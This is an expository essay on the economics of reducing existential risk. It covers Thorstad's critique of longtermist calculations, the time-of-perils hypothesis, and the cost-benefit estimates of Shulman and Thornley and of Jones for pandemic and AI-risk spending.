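The level of risk cancels out, so removing a given fraction of it is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe this century, but preventing one is worth less because another will probably follow. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only *v*, the value of one century, so removing a trillionth of it is worth a trillionth of *v*. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

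Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so it might be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. That comparison makes the problem worse for people who believe the risk is high, because a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 2% a century but only 0.05*v* if it is 20%.

The model may seem too pessimistic in assuming that later centuries are no better than this one, so Thorstad lets their value grow. If it grows in proportion to time, removing a tenth of a 20% risk gains 0.5*v*. If it grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5*v*. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the gain is 60.5*v*. Growth increases the gain far more when the risk is low. With a risk of 0.2% a century, growth with the square of time gives a gain of almost 50,000*v*.

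Thorstad also considers an action that reduces the risk in every future century, for example by founding an institution that never fails. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century gains only five-ninths of *v*, and cutting it by nine-tenths gains 45*v*. Eliminating the risk would have infinite value, but he knows of no proposal that could do so.

### Why the argument needs the time of perils

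Reducing existential risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which many writers trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. The centuries after this one are then worth 9,999*v*, so surviving this one is worth 10,000*v* in total. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% gains 2% of that, or 200*v*, compared with 0.1*v* when the danger never ended.

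For this to work, the dangerous period must be short and the later risk must be very low. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and *V*<sub>SAFE</sub> is the value of the future once it ends, the gain is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*V*<sub>SAFE</sub>.

The first part can never exceed *v*. The second can be huge, but it shrinks by a fifth with each additional century of 20% risk. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk, in multiples of *v*.

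| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, she should spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she has more reason to enjoy the time she has.

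Most people who think existential risk is high blame powerful new technologies. But future technologies will probably be even more powerful, which could just as easily be a reason to expect the risk to rise. Believers in the time of perils need a reason to expect a very large fall, such as a drop from 20% to 0.01%, which is a reduction by a factor of 2,000.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks it could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a person does in growing up. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would reduce the risk enough, or soon enough. In a united world, governments would care about everyone's safety instead of mainly their own citizens'. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would increase the importance of existential risk to their governments by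 a factor of less than seven. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations could make governments more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

Economic growth might also end the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that existential risk rises with a society's consumption and falls with its spending on safety. As people become richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research from consumption to safety. In his model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero, provided that consumption doesn't increase it much faster than safety spending reduces it. The pattern resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution increases as countries industrialise and decreases once they are rich.

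Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but doubts that it succeeds. Those most worried about existential risk usually fear engineered pandemics and AI, which depend more on technology than on consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society allocates its resources in the best possible way, but each country would prefer others to pay for preventing a global catastrophe, so the world may spend too little even when it is rich.

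Others expect settling space to make humanity safe, because a disaster on one planet would leave people alive on the others. This would help most against natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. An engineered virus could travel to Mars with the settlers, and a hostile AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach them too. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but humanity will not have them for many millennia, which would make the time of perils too long.

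Thorstad sets aside Bostrom's 2014 suggestion that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk, which he thinks needs a paper of its own. This is a large omission, since many who believe the risk is high expect AI both to cause most of it and to end it. Thorstad therefore gives good reasons to doubt three explanations of how the danger might end, but not a complete case that it won't end.

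If existential risk persists in later centuries, longtermists have less reason to prevent a catastrophe this century, but people who care only about the present generation have just as much. Suppose an extinction event would kill 8 billion people. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% saves 160 million of them in expectation, whatever happens in later centuries. Cutting it from 2% to 1.8% saves only 16 million. The same proportional cut is worth more to the present generation when the risk is high, even though its total value in the simple model is 0.1*v* in both cases. Thorstad agrees that some ways of reducing existential risk may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them, and says that his argument does little to challenge those.

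### Cumulative risk, background risk and falling populations

Thorstad's *Three mistakes*, published in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), examines particular calculations, including Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplied a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> by 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the number if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years. This assumes that the action reduces the cumulative risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe at any point in that billion years. To have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. If the risk today is 15% to 20% per century, the cut that Bostrom describes as tiny would require an enormous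 reduction, most of it in centuries that people today cannot control.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk from all the catastrophes that an action does not prevent. Thorstad reworks a study of pandemics by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which is also the source of Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figures. In one of the study's models, a $250 billion programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. The best global health charities can save one for about $100. The model assumes that 10 billion people will live on Earth for a million years unless a pandemic kills them. If total existential risk is instead 20% a century, the programme's cost per year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme also reduces pandemic risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

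The same correction changes Greaves and MacAskill's results. With ten billion lives a century and a constant risk of 20%, the expected number of future lives is about 40 billion, far below their lowest estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>. Surviving this century is then worth about 50 billion lives, including those in this century, and every figure in the last column of their table except the one for bednets falls by a factor of 2,000. Pandemic spending saves about 0.00001 lives per $100, but AI safety work still saves 0.05, twice as many as bednets. On these numbers, AI safety work is still a good use of money, though no longer an astronomically good one, and a small change to the AI estimates could make bednets the better choice.

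Thorstad's third correction is to estimates of future population. Longtermists often assume that about as many people will live in a place as it could support. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline, because people in richer societies tend to have fewer children. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill had illustrated the size of the future with a figure of 50 million billion people. Groups with large families might reverse the decline, but fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and children do not always share their parents' wish for a large family.

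Population growth matters even if humanity settles the stars. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared a long-term project with a near-term one, assuming that humanity would begin spreading through space at a tenth of the speed of light within a thousand years. The long-term project did better if the risk of extinction was below about 1.34% a century. Thorstad argues that settlers would stay on each new planet until it became crowded, which he supposes would take a thousand years. With this change alone, the long-term project does better only if the risk is below about 0.145% a century. At a risk of 1.34%, where the two projects were about equal before the change, the near-term project is now 500 times better.

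### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum critique of Thorstad, replies that nobody should be confident that humanity has only a tiny chance of surviving for a very long time. It quotes Beckstead, who thought it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If the probability is not very low, longtermists do not have to rely on tiny chances.

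This reply can succeed even if longtermists think the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 99% probability to a constant risk of 20% and a 1% probability to the risk falling to 0.01% after this century. The cut from 20% to 18% is worth 0.1*v* in the first case and 200*v* in the second, so its expected value is about 2.1*v*, more than twenty times what the simple model gives. If the risk might instead fall to one in a million, the expected value rises to about 200*v*. Even if the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive, Thorstad can keep the value low only by showing that the hypothesis is extremely improbable, or that people should give less weight to unlikely scenarios with very large payoffs.

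The critique also argues that the risk could be much lower than Thorstad supposes even if it never changes. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought at least ten times too high. Someone who finds the two equally credible should average the expected durations rather than the rates. Humanity would last about 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate and about 10,000 at Ng's, so the expected duration is 5,500 years. This makes preventing a particular catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, several times more valuable than Stern's figure alone would suggest. But 5,500 years is only 55 centuries, and Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate assumes 10,000 centuries. To get astronomical value from a constant risk, a longtermist would need to give some probability to a risk far lower than either economist's, which would also mean giving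 up the belief that humanity is in great danger now.

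## The case that counts only people alive today

If we count only people alive today, the strength of the case for reducing existential risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is within their lifetimes and how much it would cost to make one less likely.

### Danger within a lifetime

The simplest version of the argument, which involves no arithmetic, is that existential risks could kill people alive today. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance that AI would transform the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such an AI had the wrong goals, he wrote, it might kill "you and everyone you know". He made the same point about pandemics and nuclear war, since most projects to prevent them focus on the next 10 to 30 years.

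Alexander was writing in 2022, and forecasts in 2026 still differ by decades. Metaculus's list of questions on AGI (July 2026) showed that its forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

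The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that the dispute about AI is over facts, not values. Suppose someone studying bednets discovered a new malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within a few decades. She would need to convince people that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't have to share the moral outlook that led her to study bednets. Similarly, the claim that AI will kill everyone soon is controversial, but almost nobody disputes that such an event would be worth preventing.

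This makes the argument sensitive to timing. MacAskill, replying to Alexander, agreed that the world should do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he warned that if AI progress slowed, people who had joined the cause because they expected to die soon might lose interest. In an economic model from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a hypothetical planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. A planner who discounts the future at 5% a year would give up less than 35% to avoid extinction a hundred years from now.

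### Putting a price on a small risk of death

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $7 million the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life.

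Researchers estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by studying what they already do. For example, some people buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and employers pay more for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

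The American judge Richard Posner applied this method to human extinction in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He put the cost at $600 trillion, according to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book. That is $50,000 for each of 12 billion lives, a total Posner reached by doubling the number of deaths to allow for future people. Without the doubling, the cost would be $300 trillion.

Posner normally valued a life at $2 million, but he used a much lower figure when the annual probability of a disaster was below one in a million. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop a particle collider, objects that a life is not worth less because it is less likely to end. At $5 million each, the deaths of 6 billion people would cost $30 quadrillion, fifty times Posner's total.

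Posner also worked backwards from government spending. The United States spent about $2 billion a year on preventing bioterrorism, and he estimated that the worst attack would cost $1 quadrillion. The expected loss would equal the spending if the probability of such an attack were two in a million per year. Parson guessed that the real probability was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. He agreed that the risk deserved more attention, but pointed out that the calculation cannot show which measures would work.

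Jason Matheny reached a similar conclusion about asteroids in 2007. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his estimate that asteroid defence would be worth $16 billion to $32 billion a year even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. NASA spent about $150 million on near-Earth objects in 2019. In *The far future argument for confronting catastrophic threats to humanity* (2015), Baum argued more generally that people can do a lot to prevent catastrophes without appealing to benefits millions of years away. He noted that many people care only about the near future, or about themselves and their communities.

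### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed version of this argument for a government, partly because they think the longtermist argument would justify sacrifices that voters would never accept. They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

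They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. That is more than five-ninths of the world's population, which should stay below 9 billion until 2035. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, which they put at roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose programmes to lower this risk. For pandemics, they propose better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. For nuclear war, they propose taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. They would also fund research on AI safety and governance. The items they price come to about $320 billion over ten years, and they allow for up to $400 billion.

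They assume that all this would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. In a global catastrophe, each American has at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying, so the programmes reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
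4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth about $517 billion.

The benefits therefore exceed the $400 billion cost even if only Americans alive today count. Shulman and Thornley chose several of these numbers to be cautious. They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely, and they repeat the calculation with the government's main value for a statistical life and a lower discount rate.

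| Reduction in ten-year risk | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit to Americans | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5 percentage points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| 0.5 percentage points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

The cautious version passes by a smaller margin if the government values years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 for a year of healthy life, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. American researchers often use $50,000 when judging medical treatments, which would reduce the benefit to about $206 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider that figure outdated and think many of their programmes would pass even if it were used.

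On the other hand, they leave out some benefits. The same programmes would help prevent disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people and would protect people in other countries. If those countries shared the cost, even a $1 trillion programme that reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points could be worthwhile for each of them.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much people should spend on AI risk if they care only about themselves. He begins with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the first year of the pandemic by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's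 GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of income a year.

This is what people should be willing to pay to remove the whole risk, but money may remove only part of it. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of five to twenty years. They should keep moving money into safety until another dollar spent there is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income they spend on safety, this happens when

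*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the chance of extinction that remains. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption, so a value of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumed in 2023. Jones suggests lower bounds of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for risk and 180 for the value of life. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so people should spend at least about 1.8% of GDP.

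He then builds a fuller version in which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and half of it would remain however much people spent. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, bringing the total down to 0.75%. Jones finds that, even giving no weight to future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This share is much higher than 1.8% mainly because effectiveness at that level of spending is 0.275 instead of 0.01.

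The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Baseline | Less favourable to spending, or lower | More favourable, or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1%: **15.8% of GDP** | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50%: **15.8%** | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50%: **15.8%** | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
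| Value of a statistical life | $10 million: **15.8%** | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10: **15.8%** | 20: 10.2% | 5: 16.9% |

Making safety spending more effective does not always mean that people should spend more, because they can get most of the benefit for less.

The best amount can also be zero, if the first dollar spent on safety is worth less than a dollar of consumption. This happens, for example, if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks from 0% to 2%, lives worth $5 million to $15 million, and similarly wide ranges for the other assumptions in the table. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the remaining third.

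Counting future people increases the recommended spending. Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. The baseline recommendation rises from 15.8% to 29.5%, and the share of simulations in which people should spend nothing falls to 15%.

However, a check in dollars suggests that the baseline figure is too high. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, reduces each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. Yet the baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP.

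The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but treats ten years of consumption as one unit when he calculates what people give up, so the cost of safety is only a tenth of what it should be. With the full cost included, under the baseline assumptions, people facing a 1% risk should spend nothing, and 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk. Counting the future generation too raises the answer for a 1% risk to between 2% and 3%. On these assumptions, a 1% risk would therefore justify spending only if future people counted, which is the opposite of what the model was meant to show.

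The corrected result still depends on Jones's guess about how much a year's GDP could achieve. In slides from August 2025, he concluded more modestly that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. He told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he did not know the right number but that it was far more than anyone was spending.

### How large the risk is

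Shulman and Thornley say their risk estimates need not be accurate as long as the risks exceed some fairly low level. Some forecasters think the risks are much lower than Ord does.

In 2022 more than 200 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with a strong record of prediction, spent four months forecasting catastrophes in a tournament. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' results, although its author had not checked the workings. The superforecasters gave a 9% chance that, by 2100, some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is about half of Shulman and Thornley's 17%, even though the superforecasters' estimate includes catastrophes that kill far fewer people.

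Given these forecasts, a value of $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, removing 1% of the catastrophic risk up to 2030 is worth $16.5 billion to the United States. A $400 billion set of programmes would have to remove nearly a quarter of that risk to pay for itself. In Shulman and Thornley's estimates, their cautious assumption of a 0.1 percentage point reduction removes about a twentieth of the risk, and their preferred assumption of 0.5 points removes just over a quarter. Applying those proportions to the superforecasters' numbers, the programmes would be worth their cost only on the preferred assumption, and barely. The $16.5 billion is a low estimate because it assumes that each catastrophe kills exactly 10% of humanity.

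The disagreement about extinction is wider. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2050 at 0.03%, and the subject experts at 1.1%. The experts' figure is close to Jones's baseline, but the superforecasters' is so low that people should spend nothing even in his original model. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether scientific progress is worth the dangers it brings, derives yearly extinction risks of about 1 in 625,000 from the superforecasters and 1 in 4,375 from the experts. The superforecasters' strong record on ordinary questions may not carry over to unprecedented ones. Shulman and Thornley note that by June 2022 AI systems had done better on two of four benchmarks than forecasters had thought likely less than a year earlier.

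Even low forecasts justify some spending. By the superforecasters' estimates, removing 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is worth about $300 million a year to the United States alone. Ord estimated that the world spent only $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

Using Ord's estimates to count deaths is also a problem. His 10% for AI includes catastrophes that people survive, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths, so their figure for AI may be too high. Their figure for pandemics is too low, because it leaves out pandemics that kill billions of people but allow humanity to recover. They also assume that this decade is as dangerous as any other in the century, although they acknowledge that the worst danger from AI and pandemics may be more than ten years away.

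### How much money can do about it

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction is an unmeasured judgement. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley imagine a very large number of worlds that match everything people know about this one. They claim that their programmes would prevent a global catastrophe in the next decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. They call this a low bar, but the cautious calculation depends on it. If the programmes prevented a catastrophe in only one world in two thousand, the benefits would be worth $323 billion, less than the cost.

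Jones's assumptions are far more pessimistic. In his baseline case, spending $400 billion, about 1.3% of a year's American GDP, would reduce a 1% risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley start from a higher risk and expect the same money to remove a share of it about twelve times as large. Their optimism is reasonable if a few cheap and neglected measures could achieve much of the reduction, since Jones considers spending on a scale where those measures would already be funded. But neither side has evidence from a catastrophe that such spending prevented.

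Shulman and Thornley would spend about $300 billion of the $320 billion they itemise on preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion on AI, although Ord thinks AI is more dangerous than pandemics or nuclear war. If the pandemic programmes had to achieve the whole 0.1-point reduction, they would need to remove about a third of the existential risk that Ord's estimate implies for engineered pandemics this decade. The share could be smaller if many other pandemics would kill billions of people without being existential catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear war proposals.

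The pandemic programmes have a stronger justification that doesn't rely on any of these forecasts. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the risk is about 1% a year. Reducing it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the programmes cost. Shulman and Thornley think the programmes could easily achieve that reduction. A government could therefore fund most of the package to prevent another COVID-19, without believing that anything could kill 5 billion people.

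Some of the most important measures don't depend mainly on money. Parson pointed out that preventing bioterrorism might mean giving the police more powers and restricting what scientists can study or publish. Lost liberty is hard to price, and people disagree about how much of it to give up. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister who endorses Jones's argument, warns in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that even where money would help, each country may leave the others to pay.

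### Whether a risk to everyone is the sum of individual risks

Both calculations treat a 1% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a separate 1% chance of death for each person. The expected number of deaths is the same, but people might not consider the two equally bad.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, and the value may be different for larger changes. Martin and Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, expect people to pay much more than the standard value to avoid a high probability of death. That would make the usual figures too low for a large risk of extinction, although nobody can pay more than they have. This is less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley, whose programmes reduce each American's risk by only about 1 in 1,800.

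How much it is worth paying to prevent one catastrophe also depends on the risk of others. In an example from the American Economic Association's summary of research on this problem, a society that removes the threat of climate change then has somewhat less reason to pay for asteroid defence. A government should therefore compare whole sets of programmes instead of approving each one separately. Shulman and Thornley assess their programmes together, which avoids part of the problem, but they do not calculate which combination would be best.

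The most important difference is that nobody survives extinction. A worker who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay can expect her children to live on if she dies. Economists calculate the value of a statistical life from wages that reflect this expectation. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a related economic model in which having children partly makes up for the risk of one's own death, unless a person is purely selfish. Extinction removes that consolation, so parents may be willing to pay more to reduce the risk of extinction than to reduce an equal risk to themselves alone. Part of the extra amount would be for protecting children who are already alive, and an analysis limited to present people can count that part. But parents who also want their family to continue after those children have died are not concerned only with people alive today.

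## Where concern for present people and longtermism recommend different things

A longtermist and someone who cares only about people alive today can agree that governments should spend more on preventing pandemics. They are less likely to agree about where a donor should give, whether to build shelters for a few survivors, or how much danger to accept from a technology that could greatly lengthen people's lives.

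### Where a donor should give

A programme can pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of a donation. American agencies will pay at least $7 million to save a life. In 2022 GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, estimated that its recommended charities could save a life for about $4,500. Shulman and Thornley propose a $400 billion package that, on their cautious assumption, would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of up to $80,000 each. On the assumption they prefer, the cost is up to $16,000, more than three times GiveWell's figure. Some items in the package must be much better value than the average, so a donor needs a separate estimate for each cause.

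In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to estimate the cost of saving one person now alive, without counting future people.

| Cause | Cost per present life | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 for the equivalent of one human life | Ten times as cost-effective as global health |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | An estimate of $104,167, reduced about a hundredfold |
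| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk that 5 billion people die |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell |
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | $100 million to $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points |

GiveWell sometimes revises its estimate, but global health would remain the most expensive cause in the table as long as that estimate stayed above $1,250.

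The AI figure shows how simple these estimates are. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had suggested that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. The writer assumed that this would take 30 years and cost $3 billion in total. Ord puts the risk at 10%, so a 1% reduction lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of 8 billion, that saves 8 million lives at $375 each. The writer wasn't sure whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point, which would lower the cost to $37.50 per life.

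The pandemic figure involves more guesswork. It starts from the $250 billion programme that Greaves and MacAskill used, which would remove 1% of the risk. If the risk is 3%, as Ord estimates, the programme would save 2.4 million present lives at $104,167 each, more than twenty times what it costs to save a life through global health. The writer then cut the cost about a hundredfold, because the original estimate was conservative and the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. Those are good reasons to reduce the figure, but they don't show by how much. If the writer had cut it only tenfold, pandemic prevention would have cost about $10,000 per life and come last.

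Readers found other problems with the comparison. One pointed out that the figure for existential risk in general came from a proposal for a new fund, which would aim to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion it spent. That was a goal, and nobody had shown that any project could meet it at that price. Similarly, if GiveWell offered to support any charity that could save a life for $500, the offer would not prove that such charities existed.

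Another reader thought that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would achieve 10 to 100 times as much as later donations. If later donations for AI safety are 10 to 100 times less effective than the table suggests, they cost between $3,750 and $37,500 per life saved, and global health is probably the better choice. A third reader cited earlier estimates in which AI safety saved present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but only for roughly the first $3 billion. The writer replied that AI safety was such a young field that it might have no easy early gains to use up.

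The table also counts all 8 billion people alive today as potential victims, even though the catastrophe could happen at any time this century. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the catastrophe is equally likely in every year of the century, only about 40% of them will still be alive when it happens, and the cost of AI safety rises from $375 to about $940 per present life. Those still alive will also be older and have fewer years to lose, whereas some of GiveWell's charities mainly save young children. The correction is much smaller for someone who expects the danger from AI within 20 years.

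For the same reason, animal welfare work loses most of its value if only creatures alive today count. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, so a campaign against cages mostly helps chickens that have not yet hatched.

After these corrections, a donor who counts only present people could reasonably choose either AI safety or global health. Even moderate concern for future people favours AI safety. If existential risk stays at 20% a century, as Thorstad pessimistically assumes, surviving this century is still worth about 50 billion lives. The cost of AI safety then falls from $375 to $60 per life, and stays well below GiveWell's figure even if later donations achieve only a tenth as much. One reader thought existential risk would probably be the top priority for anyone who valued future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, and most longtermists value them far more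 than that.

### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Longtermists and people who count only the living can also rank two global catastrophes differently. Suppose a government can remove 1% of this century's risk of nuclear war or 1% of its risk of an engineered pandemic, for the same price. Ord gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which might kill 5 billion people, so the first option saves 2.5 million lives in expectation. With a 3% chance of a pandemic that kills all 8 billion people, the second saves 2.4 million. To someone who counts only deaths, the two options are almost equally good.

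But Ord thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, compared with 3% from engineered pandemics, so the pandemic option reduces existential risk 30 times as much as the nuclear option. If the chance of nuclear war is 40%, as the forum writer assumed, ranking the options by present lives saved conflicts outright with ranking them by existential risk reduced. Removing 1% of that risk would save 20 million present lives, about eight times as many as the pandemic option at the same price. The pandemic option would still reduce existential risk more, even if the existential risk from nuclear war rose in proportion, to 0.8%. Pandemics are slightly ahead on present lives in the writer's table only because the writer had cut the estimated cost of preventing them about a hundredfold.

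Shulman and Thornley conclude that, with a fixed budget, a government committed to strong longtermism would probably move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. They add that it has reason to be cautious, because a nuclear war that didn't kill everyone could still leave humanity more vulnerable to the next catastrophe and could make the societies that shape the future worse.

### Shelters for a few survivors

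The disagreement is much larger over refuges, which are well-equipped shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods", because they improve humanity's prospects without doing much for people alive today.

A hypothetical refuge costs $1 billion and holds 5,000 people. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside it, the refuge saves five people in expectation, at $200 million each, so it fails even a generous government cost-benefit test. But if its occupants would go on to rebuild civilisation, it also lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If 10<sup>14</sup> future lives depend on avoiding extinction, the refuge saves 100 billion of them in expectation, at one cent each.

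This example also shows why the fund's threshold is a misleading estimate of the cost of saving present lives. A refuge that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points for $1 billion meets the strictest version of the threshold. Multiplying that reduction by 8 billion people gives a cost of $125 per present life, but the refuge saves only five people. The proposal for the threshold drew partly on such projects.

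Some recovery measures help both present and future people. Resilient foods, which people could produce even if smoke blocked out the sun, might keep billions alive after a nuclear war and help civilisation recover. A plan that helps only the last few thousand survivors gets almost all its value from its effects on future people.

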